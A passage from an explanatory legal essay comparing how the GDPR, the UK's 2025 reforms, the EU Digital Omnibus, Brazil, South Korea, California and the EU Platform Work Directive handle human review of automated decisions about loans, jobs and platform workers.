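Nouwens and colleagues studied refusal more directly in a smaller experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). They showed 40 people different designs of the notices that ask for consent to online tracking. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain with so few participants, and most people care less about cookies than about loans. Still, the people who agreed only when the button was missing presumably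 didn't want tracking any more than they did when it was there. If an extra click makes that much difference, a lender that offers no way to refuse learns almost nothing about what its customers want when they all accept.

### Choosing speed

There is still a good case for letting people consent. Someone whose fridge has just broken may prefer a loan decision in one minute to a more considered one days later. Others may not want to discuss their debts with a loan officer, or may expect the officer to be prejudiced against them. It would be patronising to make these people wait for a human for their own good. The Rome court made a similar point in 2018 when it defended private parties' freedom to set up a rating system. The argument is quite convincing for members who paid to advertise a good reputation.

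An applicant who chooses a quick automated decision also keeps the right to request human review. If the applicant with the broken fridge is refused, she can ask for a human the same afternoon, so a mistaken consent only delays her. This depends on the review working, however, and Foodinho's couriers had been entitled to one for years without getting it.

A fair version would start by offering a human decision on equal terms. The bank would put two buttons of the same size on the same page, one for an immediate decision by software and one for a decision by an employee within, say, two working days, with the same interest rate and lending criteria for both. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a bank that asks customers for consent to share their payment details for marketing. In the Board's view, consent is not freely given if customers who refuse may have to pay higher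 fees. An applicant who must pay €50 extra or wait six weeks for a human decision is in much the same position.

The employee would need the authority and the information to reach a different answer, or the second button would only produce the same answer more slowly. The bank would also have to ignore which button people pressed. If applicants with good records mostly choose the software, a lender will be tempted to treat a request for a human as a sign of bad credit. Applicants would soon learn not to ask for a human, and their consent to the software would no longer mean much.

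The obvious objection to letting applicants choose a human instead of automated scoring is cost, which depends on how many do. A bank can afford a few such requests. If half of all applicants choose a human, the expense is real, but the bank also learns that half its customers had been consenting to scoring they did not want.

Offering a human alternative would work for loans, and for many jobs if the employer can read the applications of everyone who asks, but not for assigning rides or hot meals, because a person would be too slow to provide the same service. A platform that cannot offer a human alternative should argue that automation is necessary for its contracts and accept the duties that come with that exemption, because its workers would have no other option to choose if it asked for their consent.

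## The UK and the EU rewrite the rule

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a British company can now let software make most serious decisions about people without asking for their consent or showing that a contract requires it. The European Commission proposed a narrower change in November 2025, which would keep the three exemptions in Article 22 but make the contract exemption much easier to use. Under both, people can still ask for a human review afterwards.

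### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The 2025 Act, which became law on 19 June that year, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the scope test in Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. As before, it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. So the more a loan officer's answer depends on a credit score, the harder it is for the bank to call her involvement meaningful. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case, but that ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

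The Act doesn't specify how much time, information or authority a human reviewer needs. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers this in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote under the old Article 22. Its standard is close to the Dutch authority's. Reviewers must weigh the software's recommendation and be able to go against it, and they may not apply it routinely.

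Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement and which effects count as significant. A minister could use this power to rule that a ten-second glance at a screen never counts as meaningful involvement, or that some fairly cursory check always does.

Article 22B still bars software from taking a significant decision alone if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of that data. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. This is very similar to the fourth paragraph of the old article. It could matter to ordinary lenders, because software that reads an applicant's bank statements will find payments to clinics,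 churches and trade unions. A lender that wants to automate its refusals would be wise to exclude such payments from the calculation.

Article 22B also bars controllers from making significant decisions solely by automated means when they rely on "recognised legitimate interests". The same Act created this legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people.

All other solely automated decisions are now permitted in principle. The controller still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but this can be its own legitimate interest, which the original Article 22 did not accept.

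In return, Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about significant decisions that software has made about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are in one respect better than the text of Article 22(3), because they cover every solely automated significant decision, including those that a law authorises.

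Article 22C sets no deadline for the review. It also requires only "human intervention", without the word "meaningful" that Article 22A uses for a human's part in the original decision. A British court would probably expect the reviewer to be able to change the outcome, since a right to contest a decision is otherwise worth very little. But Parliament could have said so, and in a law that relies so heavily on review on request it is a strange thing to leave out. (Ministers can repair this too, because Article 22D lets them add to the safeguards and specify measures that are not good enough.)

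### The Commission's clause

The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 is a small part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft marked up against the Commission's proposal, reproduces the clause. The clause would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with one, under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

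The proposal keeps the same list of exemptions but adds that the contract exemption would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Recital 38 explains that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive.

The most obvious alternative in the Article 29 Working Party's test of less intrusive means is to have an employee decide. The Commission's clause removes that alternative, so software is compared only with other software.

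It is hard to say what "necessary" would still exclude. A bank must decide whether to lend before it can make a loan, so the decision is always necessary for the contract, whether a person or software makes it. Likewise, an employer must choose among applicants before it can hire. The Working Party's example was an employer with tens of thousands of applications. Under the Commission's text, an employer with 40 could apparently let software reject 35 of them, and it would no longer matter that a manager could read all 40 in an afternoon.

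A platform would still have to show that the decision itself serves the contract. A delivery company that could fill shifts without ranking its couriers might struggle to show this for a ranking. The exemption would also still require a contract between the person and "a data controller", so the change would not help the Austrian credit agency KSV1870, which had no contract with the man it scored. In the UK, a credit agency no longer needs an exemption as long as it keeps sensitive data out of the score.

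| | Original Article 22 | UK since February 2026 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated serious decisions | Banned unless an exemption applies | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed only under an exemption |
| Contract exemption | Automation must be necessary | Matters only for sensitive data | Applies even if a human could decide |
| Sensitive data | Exemption, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law plus a substantial public interest | No change |
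| Human review on request | Under the contract and consent exemptions, and since the SCHUFA ruling also under authorising laws | For all solely automated serious decisions | No change intended |
| What counts as human involvement | Left to regulators and courts | Must be "meaningful"; ministers may specify | Left to regulators and courts |

It is fair to say that the Commission intended no change, but its proposal contains a drafting error. Article 22(3) grants human review in the cases listed in points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2. The proposal moved that list into paragraph 1 and abolished paragraph 2, but did not update the reference in Article 22(3). Any court would presumably read the reference as pointing to the new list. Still, the proposal was meant to provide legal certainty, and it would have made the right to human review depend on a paragraph that no longer existed.

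### Eleven months in the Council

The Commission's proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agree on a text. The Council began work in January 2026 under the Cypriot presidency. In February, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package that objected to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That dispute drew far more attention than Article 22.

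The Presidency's first compromise text, dated 20 February, dropped the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi advised the governments to reject any reopening of the article. In *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the same draft, it took the deletion as a sign that policymakers were listening.

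The change came back in April, in the Presidency's second draft. In an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency wrote that several delegations had asked it to keep the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. The new text kept that structure and included a recital under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without software. The Presidency wrote that it had considered the data protection authorities' joint opinion when preparing the draft, but it credited the new Article 22 to the delegations.

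The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, followed the same plan. Article 22 again opens with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The draft also restates the safeguards with a correct reference, which fixes the Commission's error. But it keeps the part of the Commission's proposal that matters most to an applicant, because under recital 38 a controller is still not barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported the restored right in recital 38, which makes the draft sound more protective than it was.

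That idea would carry somewhat more weight in the article than in a recital, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind anyone by themselves and cannot override the articles. If Article 22 still required an automated decision to be "necessary", and only a recital explained that a human alternative was irrelevant, a judge who had read the Court of Justice's strict rulings on necessity might give the recital little weight. Barczentewicz (2026), who wants more reform, made a broader complaint of this kind in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. In his view, the Council was moving substance from the articles to the recitals, which leaves regulators with more power to interpret the law as strictly as before.

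In a note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the Presidency of the Council of the EU defended the compromise by listing 17 measures that would simplify the GDPR and the cookie rules. The list did not include a change to Article 22. The Presidency may have dropped the change, or it may have stopped counting it as a simplification once the prohibition was back.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency. The agreed text is document ST 14756/2026. News reports concentrated on parts other than Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covered personal data, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and campaigners attacked a clause on training AI. None of this establishes whether the agreed text keeps the May version of Article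 22, so a lawyer who wants to rely on the clause or challenge it should check the wording of that document rather than depend on earlier reports that the Council had deleted the clause.

According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament expects to have its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The part of the package that postponed duties under the AI Act passed in time. For now, the original Article 22 applies throughout the EU.

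### One refused loan

The example of the woman whose bank refused her a loan overnight shows how the changes would work. Suppose software alone refused her because of a poor credit score, it used no sensitive data, and the bank never asked for her consent. The bank employs loan officers who could have read her application.

Under the original Article 22, a loan applicant refused by a bank's software can first argue that the refusal was illegal. The bank has to show that it needed an automated decision for the contract, and she can reply that the software could have accepted the good applications and passed the doubtful ones to a loan officer. If a regulator agrees with her, it can fine the bank or order it to stop, whether or not she ever asked for a review. If the regulator sides with the bank, as the Austrian authority did with an energy supplier, she can still demand a human review, give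 her side and contest the result.

A loan applicant in the UK can no longer argue that the bank had no need to automate its refusal because loan officers were available. The bank may automate the refusal because it has a legitimate interest in assessing applicants cheaply. It must give her information about the decision, and she can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. If she discovers that the software marked her down for payments to a psychiatric clinic, she can argue that the decision used health data and that the bank needed her explicit consent.

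Under the Commission's text, the bank must still name an exemption, so she can ask which one it relies on. It will answer that it had to decide on her application before it could lend to her, which is probably enough. She might argue that the software used data irrelevant to the loan, or that a less intrusive program would have worked equally well, but she would need an expert to show either. Her rights to a review would stay the same as today.

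The Council's May draft would lead to much the same result, but with less certainty. She could cite her "right not to be subject to" the decision, the bank could cite recital 38, and a court would have to decide how much legal effect a recital can have.

In all these versions, she can ask for human review after the refusal, but she can no longer argue that a human should have reviewed her case before it. This matters only if the bank would have failed the old necessity test, which regulators have seldom applied strictly. The Commission's text would not have changed the outcome for Foodinho or the Austrian supplier, whose claims to the exemption succeeded anyway. It would, however, prevent regulators and courts from becoming stricter, as some had begun to do in related areas of law.

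### Would the law be clearer?

In recital 38, the Commission justifies its clause by the need for greater legal certainty, and the argument has some merit. Regulators have applied the word "necessary" in quite different ways, so a lender that operates in several countries cannot easily tell whether its instant refusals are legal, as it could under the Commission's text.

The UK rule is clearer still for the same lender, and it may also make companies more willing to admit that they automate decisions. Under the original Article 22, a company needs an exemption if it admits its software decides alone, so it has a strong reason to claim that a human was involved. Uber described its Risk team to several courts, and Foodinho told couriers that it made no automated decisions. A British company has much less to gain from such a claim, because automation is lawful either way and the claim would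 only spare it from providing the safeguards. If more companies admit to automating decisions, more people will learn that they can ask for a review.

Some companies will still want to avoid those costs, and they can do so by having an employee review the decisions. Most of the Uber litigation was about whether human involvement was genuine, and neither reform ends such disputes. In the UK, access to the safeguards now depends only on that question, because a customer has no claim under Article 22C if an employee has "meaningfully" considered their file.

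EDRi's first objection to the Commission's text on Article 22 is that it turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions (EDRi, 2026). The two are logically the same, because a bank that may automate "only where" an exemption applies is forbidden to automate where none does. The new wording would even end the old argument that Article 22 has no effect until somebody invokes it, because it no longer refers to a right. EDRi's objection is stronger if it is about how judges read laws. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so a lawyer defending a bank would much rather argue about the conditions of a permission.

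EDRi's second objection, that the wider test of necessity gives controllers far more discretion, is the stronger one. It is correct about the clause, and it also applies to the Council's April and May drafts, even though they restored the prohibition.

### What would it save, and who would pay?

The other argument for both reforms is cost. When review happens on request, employees spend their time on the people who care about the outcome. This is a sensible way to run an appeals process, as long as people who have been wronged do appeal.

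A hypothetical lender's software refuses 1,000 people in a month. If German banks and online sellers are right in estimating that about 6% of refusals are unjustified, 60 of these people should have got credit. Employees who spend half an hour reviewing each refusal before it goes out need 500 hours and, if they make no mistakes, correct all 60 wrongful refusals. If the lender instead reviews refusals only on request, and 100 people ask, including 12 of the 60, the reviews take 50 hours and 48 people remain wrongly refused. The lender saves 450 hours, or a little over nine for each of those 48 people.

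Nine hours of an employee's time is too much to prevent one mistake about a pair of shoes bought on credit, but it seems reasonable for a mortgage or a household's electricity. Both reforms treat these cases alike, as long as the decision has a significant effect. A better clause might have treated automation as necessary for small or urgent contracts and kept the old test for the rest.

The weakest point in the scheme is that nobody seems to know how many people ask for review. The Commission published no figures on how many people would lose advance review or how many use review on request. The Presidency acknowledged in its note of 11 June that a significant number of governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment for the package. Germany, which voted against the Council's position along with Austria and Estonia, had wanted one, according to Rudl. Two days after the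 vote, the privacy organisation noyb published *AI*, which similarly criticised the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. It focused on the clause on AI training, but the criticism applies at least as well to Article 22. The Commission says it wants to keep the same level of protection, but without figures nobody can check whether the package would do so.

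Workers have particular reason to worry because employers can rarely rely on consent, so the contract exemption, which the Commission would widen, suits them best. A rejected job applicant is also less likely than a borrower to demand a review, since she may never learn why she was rejected and may want to apply to the same company again. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, objected to the package partly because it would make automated decisions easier.

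The critics' best evidence is the record of review on request, which did little for Foodinho's couriers or the Austrian energy customer. They were already subject to the arrangement the UK has now made general, in which software may decide and the person has to ask for human review.

The supporters can answer that these were failures of enforcement, and that a regulator with less to argue about could spend its time checking whether reviews take place. That could well happen in the UK. The ICO no longer has to consider whether a bank's automation was necessary, and could instead ask each large lender how many refused applicants requested a human last year, how long they waited and how many refusals the reviewers reversed. Those three numbers would be more informative about the new law than its text, but Articles 22A to 22D don't oblige companies to publish them, and neither does the Commission's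 proposal or the Council's May draft.

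## Brazil and South Korea

In Brazil, people can ask for a review of an automated decision even if they consented to it or a contract required it. But Brazilian law no longer requires a human to do the review, so Brazilians may not be better off than people in Europe, even if exemptions are the main reason Europeans go without human review. South Korean law provides for human review, but not when the automated decision is based on consent, a contract or a statute.

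### How Brazil lost the human reviewer

Brazil passed its general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), in 2018, and it took effect in September 2020. Article 20 lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their professional, consumer or credit profile. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's "similarly significant" effect. On request, the controller must also explain its criteria and procedures, though it may withhold trade secrets. The data protection authority may audit a controller that withholds them, according to lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*.

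Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law doesn't ban automated decisions, so it needs no exemptions from a ban. A Brazilian bank may let software refuse loans as long as it reviews a refusal when the applicant asks. The UK has had a similar rule since February 2026, except that British applicants can insist on human intervention.

The data protection law that Brazil's Congress passed in 2018 gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". President Michel Temer deleted those words by executive order at the end of the year, before the law took effect. When Congress turned the order into an ordinary statute in 2019, it restored the requirement in a new third paragraph of Article 20 and told the data protection authority to consider a company's size when applying it. Temer's successor, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed the paragraph that July.

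According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Alterações na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2019), the government argued that mandatory human review would damage the business models of many companies, especially startups, and lead lenders to offer less consumer credit on worse terms, affecting inflation and monetary policy. The economy and science ministries, the comptroller general's office and the central bank supported the veto.

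The concern about credit is reasonable because lenders pass on their costs, but the paragraph required a human reviewer only for people who asked for one. Even 600 half-hour reviews a year would take one employee about two months, which seems unlikely to affect inflation. The paragraph also addressed the concern about startups by letting the authority ask less of small companies.

Congress considered the eight other vetoes to the statute on 24 September 2019 and overrode five. It later let the veto to Article 20 stand, so another machine could now carry out the review, as the state-owned IT company Serpro explained in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*. The law doesn't specify who or what should carry out the review, and Silva and Silva criticise the resulting legal uncertainty.

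A review by software can still be useful. If a lender refused a woman because her file included somebody else's unpaid debt, correcting the file and running the program again may be all she needs. A second run won't help an applicant whose data are correct but whose circumstances the program cannot take into account, and Article 20 doesn't require the controller to use a different program for the review.

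### Drivers in the Brazilian courts

In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, ruled in the case of a driver excluded from a ride-hailing platform. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, a regular study of data protection rulings, summarises the judgment (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026). The court held that the information a platform uses to exclude a driver is personal data, so the LGPD applies, and that drivers have a right to a review under Article 20. A platform may suspend a driver without notice if there is a risk to itself or its users, but afterwards it must give the reasons, let the driver respond and be prepared to revise the decision.

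This gives drivers more than the text of Article 20, which doesn't mention a right to respond. But the summary mentions no duty to have a human consider the response. Courts have since also cited the judgment in platforms' favour, for the rule that excluding a driver is not abusive if the platform examined his explanation and still concluded that he had broken its terms.

In 2019, a platform would in practice have needed an employee to read and answer a driver's explanation. A language model can now do both, so the words that Bolsonaro vetoed would make more difference today than they would have then.

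Lower courts still disagree about what drivers can claim. According to Silva and colleagues, some hold that a platform may not block an account without offering the driver a defence or human review, and they order it to reactivate the account and pay moral damages. These rulings have in effect restored human review for the drivers in those cases. Other courts award damages only if the driver proves that he asked for a review, which is hard on drivers who did not know they could ask for one.

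The 2026 study collected more than 24,000 rulings from one year and analysed 5,555 in depth, compared with 274 in the project's first year. Those totals cover the whole law, including data leaks and the tracking of employees, so they don't show how many people relied on Article 20 or how often they won.

A driver who gets to court also has to deal with the platform's evidence. The appeal court of Minas Gerais state, TJMG, relied on Uber's own system records and screenshots when it upheld a driver's exclusion. It reasoned that most of the evidence will come from the app because Uber and its drivers deal with each other entirely through it. That is realistic, but these records may contain the mistake the driver is complaining about. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had demanded more from Uber in 2023, asking for evidence of what the company's reviewers had actually done.

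### Could the human come back?

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, is reviewing Article 20. Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* reports that in May 2025 the ANPD published a note summarising responses to a public consultation on AI and automated decisions, as part of its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. The note doesn't bind companies. If the ANPD went on to require a human reviewer in every case, companies would point out that the president vetoed that requirement and Congress let the veto stand. The ANPD could more easily defend a rule that defined what a review must achieve, for example that the reviewer must be able to consider facts the first program ignored.

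The pending AI bill is a more promising route, because Congress can reverse its own decision. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 includes a right to human review for people affected by high-risk AI systems, but the right depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The bill would therefore restore human review for only some decisions, and companies could argue about those conditions.

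### The right to refuse in South Korea

South Korea added Article 37-2 to its Personal Information Protection Act in March 2023, and the article took effect a year later. It applies to final decisions that a system makes without "substantive human intervention", in the words of the law firm network Ius Laboris. As in the EU, decisions that receive only nominal human review are still covered.

If such a decision significantly affects someone's rights or duties, that person may refuse it. The company must then choose either to stop applying the decision or to have a human process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason to do neither, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*.

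The right to refuse has exceptions for consent, a basis in law, and a contract with the person. KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* identifies them only by their numbers in the act's general list of grounds for using personal data. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024), people cannot refuse an automated decision if a consent form or contract clearly told them about it in advance, or if a law expressly provides for it.

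These exemptions are nearly the same as those in Article 22 of the GDPR, but their effect is much harsher. A company in the EU that relies on a contract or consent must still offer human intervention, whereas in South Korea the person loses their only means of getting it. Consent is also easier to obtain in South Korea, because the exception refers to ordinary consent to the use of data, not to separate, explicit consent to the automated decision. The act forbids companies to withhold a service from someone who declines an optional consent, but a company that relies on its contract doesn't need consent.

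The right to refuse an automated decision applies mainly where a company relies on another ground, such as its own legitimate interests. The GDPR doesn't accept legitimate interests as a ground for such decisions.

Someone who cannot refuse may still request an explanation or a review. The explanation must cover the result, the main types of personal data used, the main criteria (such as how those data affected the decision) and the procedure. For a review, the person submits an opinion or additional data. The company must consider whether it can take these into account and must report the outcome. The decree requires human involvement only after a refusal, so software can apparently do this review, as in Brazil. The company has 30 days to respond and may extend that twice, by up to 30 days each time.

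Article 37-2 does not cover two large groups of decisions. Public authorities may issue fully automated decisions under a separate 2021 act, unless they have discretion in the matter, as the digital rights network APC notes. For credit evaluations, similar provisions in the Credit Information Act take precedence, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. The article still covers job applicants and platform workers, but employers can give the required notice in a consent form and platforms can include it in their contracts.

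### No known sanctions

Neither country's regulator is known to have punished a company for breaching these rights. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission is otherwise quite willing to impose fines. Its fines and penalties rose by 108.3 billion won in 2025, to 167.7 billion, because of a fine on the phone company SK Telecom, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times*. The commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, focused on data leaks when she addressed parliament in October 2026, as 안 and 최 (2026) reported for the news site iNews24. In Brazil, the ANPD's first sanction was against a company that offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election advertising.

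The exceptions may explain part of the South Korean record, since a company cannot violate a right to refuse that its workers don't have, but they can't explain the Brazilian record, because Article 20 has no such exceptions. In both countries, a company can automate first and breaks the review rules only if it responds badly to a request. When a driver's appeal goes unanswered, the driver may be the only person who knows, whereas millions of people may hear about a data leak.

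In September 2026 the South Korean commission told five companies to improve how they handle privacy matters. According to the news outlet NewsTomato, the AI company Wrtn had not answered an inquiry about privacy rights, Tesla Korea had replied in English, and DeepSeek had replied in Chinese. These cases did not concern automated decisions, but a person who wants to refuse one may have to use the same channels.

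The commission could check compliance with part of Article 37-2 without waiting for complaints. Companies must normally disclose on their websites that they make automated decisions, what data they use and how people can refuse or ask for an explanation. An official could spend a few days checking the websites of the fifty largest platforms and employers for these notices. If the commission also asked each company for its legal ground, it would learn how many rely on the exceptions.

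### The same suspension in both countries

Suppose that software suspends a driver on a Friday evening because his long detours look like fraud. In fact, roadworks had closed a bridge.

In Brazil, the driver can ask for the reasons and a review, whatever the terms of his contract. The platform may use a second program for the review. If that program can check for road closures, he might be working again within minutes instead of waiting until Monday for an employee. If it only measures the detours again, it will confirm the suspension. He can then sue, and some judges would order his account reactivated because no human had considered his case. A copy of his request would be useful because other judges would want proof of it before awarding damages.

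In South Korea, whether he can refuse the decision depends on the legal basis the platform chose before he started driving for it. If the platform relied on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, he can refuse. The platform must then lift the suspension or have a person decide again, unless it has a compelling reason to do neither. If it relied on the contract, and the terms clearly told him that software suspends accounts for suspected fraud, he can't refuse. He can mention the bridge and ask for a review, but the platform may take up to 90 days to answer and may do so without a person considering his request.

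A platform that wants to avoid human review in South Korea therefore has good reason to put the notice in its contract. A driver could still dispute whether the contract required an automated suspension, but he would have to win that argument before he could demand human review. Abolishing the contract exception would let him demand it immediately. Brazilian law has no such exception, and a driver there would need the words "by a natural person" restored to the law to have a right to human review.

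## California and the EU's Platform Work Directive

California and the EU have each adopted a law whose rules on human review differ from Article 22. A California business that uses software to make serious decisions about people must generally let them opt out, but it may refuse if they can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions about platform workers from the start, regardless of what the workers have signed.

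Neither law has an enforcement record yet, so a comparison can show how their designs differ but not how well they work. California businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law.

### Which decisions California covers

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, protects workers and job applicants as well as customers. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted rules under the act on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. However, CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced that businesses would have another year to prepare for the duties on automated decisions.

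The rules apply to "significant decisions", defined in the text quoted by the payments news site PYMNTS as those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, pay, or healthcare. This list is easier to apply than Article 22's phrase "similarly significantly affects", because a refused mortgage is covered without any need to assess how serious its effects are.

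The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services" from an earlier version of the rules to make them simpler to implement. The Austrian whom an energy supplier refused within a minute would therefore probably have no claim in California. The rules cover the assignment of work only for employees, so software may allocate rides to self-employed drivers without triggering them, but decisions about those drivers' pay are covered.

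### Opting out or appealing

Before a business uses the technology for a significant decision, it must give notice of why it uses the technology, how the technology works and how it would decide about someone who opts out. If a person opts out in advance, the business may not start processing her data with the technology, according to myctrl.tools' *7221(m)*. This reverses the GDPR's consent exemption, because the business may use the technology unless she objects.

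A business can avoid offering the opt-out by offering an appeal. It must designate a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, according to the National Law Review. Two more exceptions, for certain decisions in education and at work, require no human at all. They apply if the technology works as intended and does not discriminate, as Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025) explains. A business therefore has four options:

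| How the business decides | What it owes the person under these rules |
|---|---|
| An employee is genuinely involved | Nothing |
| Software decides, with an opt-out | Notice, an explanation on request, and a different way of deciding if she opts out |
| Software decides, with an appeal | Notice, an explanation on request, and a human reviewer if she appeals |
| Software decides on admission, hiring, work assignments or pay, works as intended and does not discriminate | Notice and an explanation on request |

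In the third row, a business gets the exception only if it offers review. Article 22(3) has the same aim, but it makes review a duty that follows from the exemption rather than a condition of it. The Italian regulator could therefore accept Foodinho's contract exemption even though its couriers had no proper review. A California business that offers no working appeal doesn't qualify for the exception, so it must let people opt out. This should give businesses a stronger reason to take appeals seriously, since a lender that loses the exception must find another way to decide about everyone who opts out.

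The person still has to know that she can appeal. The CPPA's original proposal would have required businesses to send a notice after an adverse decision, but the agency deleted it. The agency also let businesses combine the notice they give before a decision with the one they give when they collect personal data. A loan applicant may therefore read about her right to appeal only once, among other privacy information, before she has any reason to care about it. Adding a sentence about appeals to each refusal would cost a business almost nothing, and dropping the requirement was probably the agency's worst concession on human review.

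The California rule in the last row of the table is worse for job applicants than Article 22(3), because an employer does not have to offer them human intervention if its software works as intended and does not discriminate. Applicants would have trouble disproving either condition, because they see only their own rejections.

### When an employee is involved

Most of the decisions that fall outside California's rules are likely to do so because of the first row of the table. The rules cover technology that "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and a business substantially replaces it when it uses the software's output "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described this definition as relatively narrow.

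An earlier version, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that an employee uses as a key factor. Under that draft, the rules would have covered a tenant score if a landlord's employee relied heavily on it. The final version doesn't cover the score if the employee is sufficiently involved. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it.

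Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* lists three conditions for human involvement, which a clerk who only clicks "confirm" would not meet. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This definition is close to what European regulators call meaningful review, and it is better than the one in many laws. The firm also notes that the rules never define "replace" on its own, which leaves some room for argument about borderline cases.

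Lawyers writing in the National Law Review have already advised businesses that the rules do not cover a tool with enough human involvement. That is fine if businesses respond by hiring competent reviewers. But each business is the first to judge its own process, and a business that overestimates its reviewers will send no notice and offer no appeal. The people it turns down will then have little reason to suspect that software made the decision.

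The lack of any reference to artificial intelligence in the rules is a less serious problem. The CPPA removed every such reference after pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups, as StateScoop reported. One commenter worried that companies would call their systems AI and claim to be exempt. The CPPA replied that the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, which seems right.

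### Which decisions a human must take

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers only platform work but regulates it more strictly. It applies to platforms that organise work in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

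Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any equally harmful decision. This requires human review before the decision takes effect, with no exemptions. The rule covers temporary blocks as well as permanent ones, so a platform could not avoid it by arguing that a short block has no significant effect, the argument that persuaded the Amsterdam District Court in March 2021.

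The word "restrict" may cover more than platforms expect. Recital 46 defines it as any limitation on a person's ability to work through the account, including access to assignments. A courier whose low score keeps him out of the booking calendar until the good shifts are taken could argue that software has restricted his account. If courts agreed, a human would have to approve each such restriction, and ranking thousands of couriers every week would become impractical. Courts may well avoid that result by confining the article to individual sanctions.

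Software may still assign rides, set pay and evaluate performance, so the GDPR's contract exemption remains useful to platforms for those decisions.

Article 10(5) requires a decision "by a human being" but does not say that the human's involvement must be meaningful, so a platform whose employee approves fifty terminations in ten minutes arguably complies. Other provisions make this harder to defend. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them, much as the AI Act requires of people who oversee high-risk systems. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. In the Dutch cases, such evidence could have shown fairly quickly whether Uber's investigators ever disagreed with the software.

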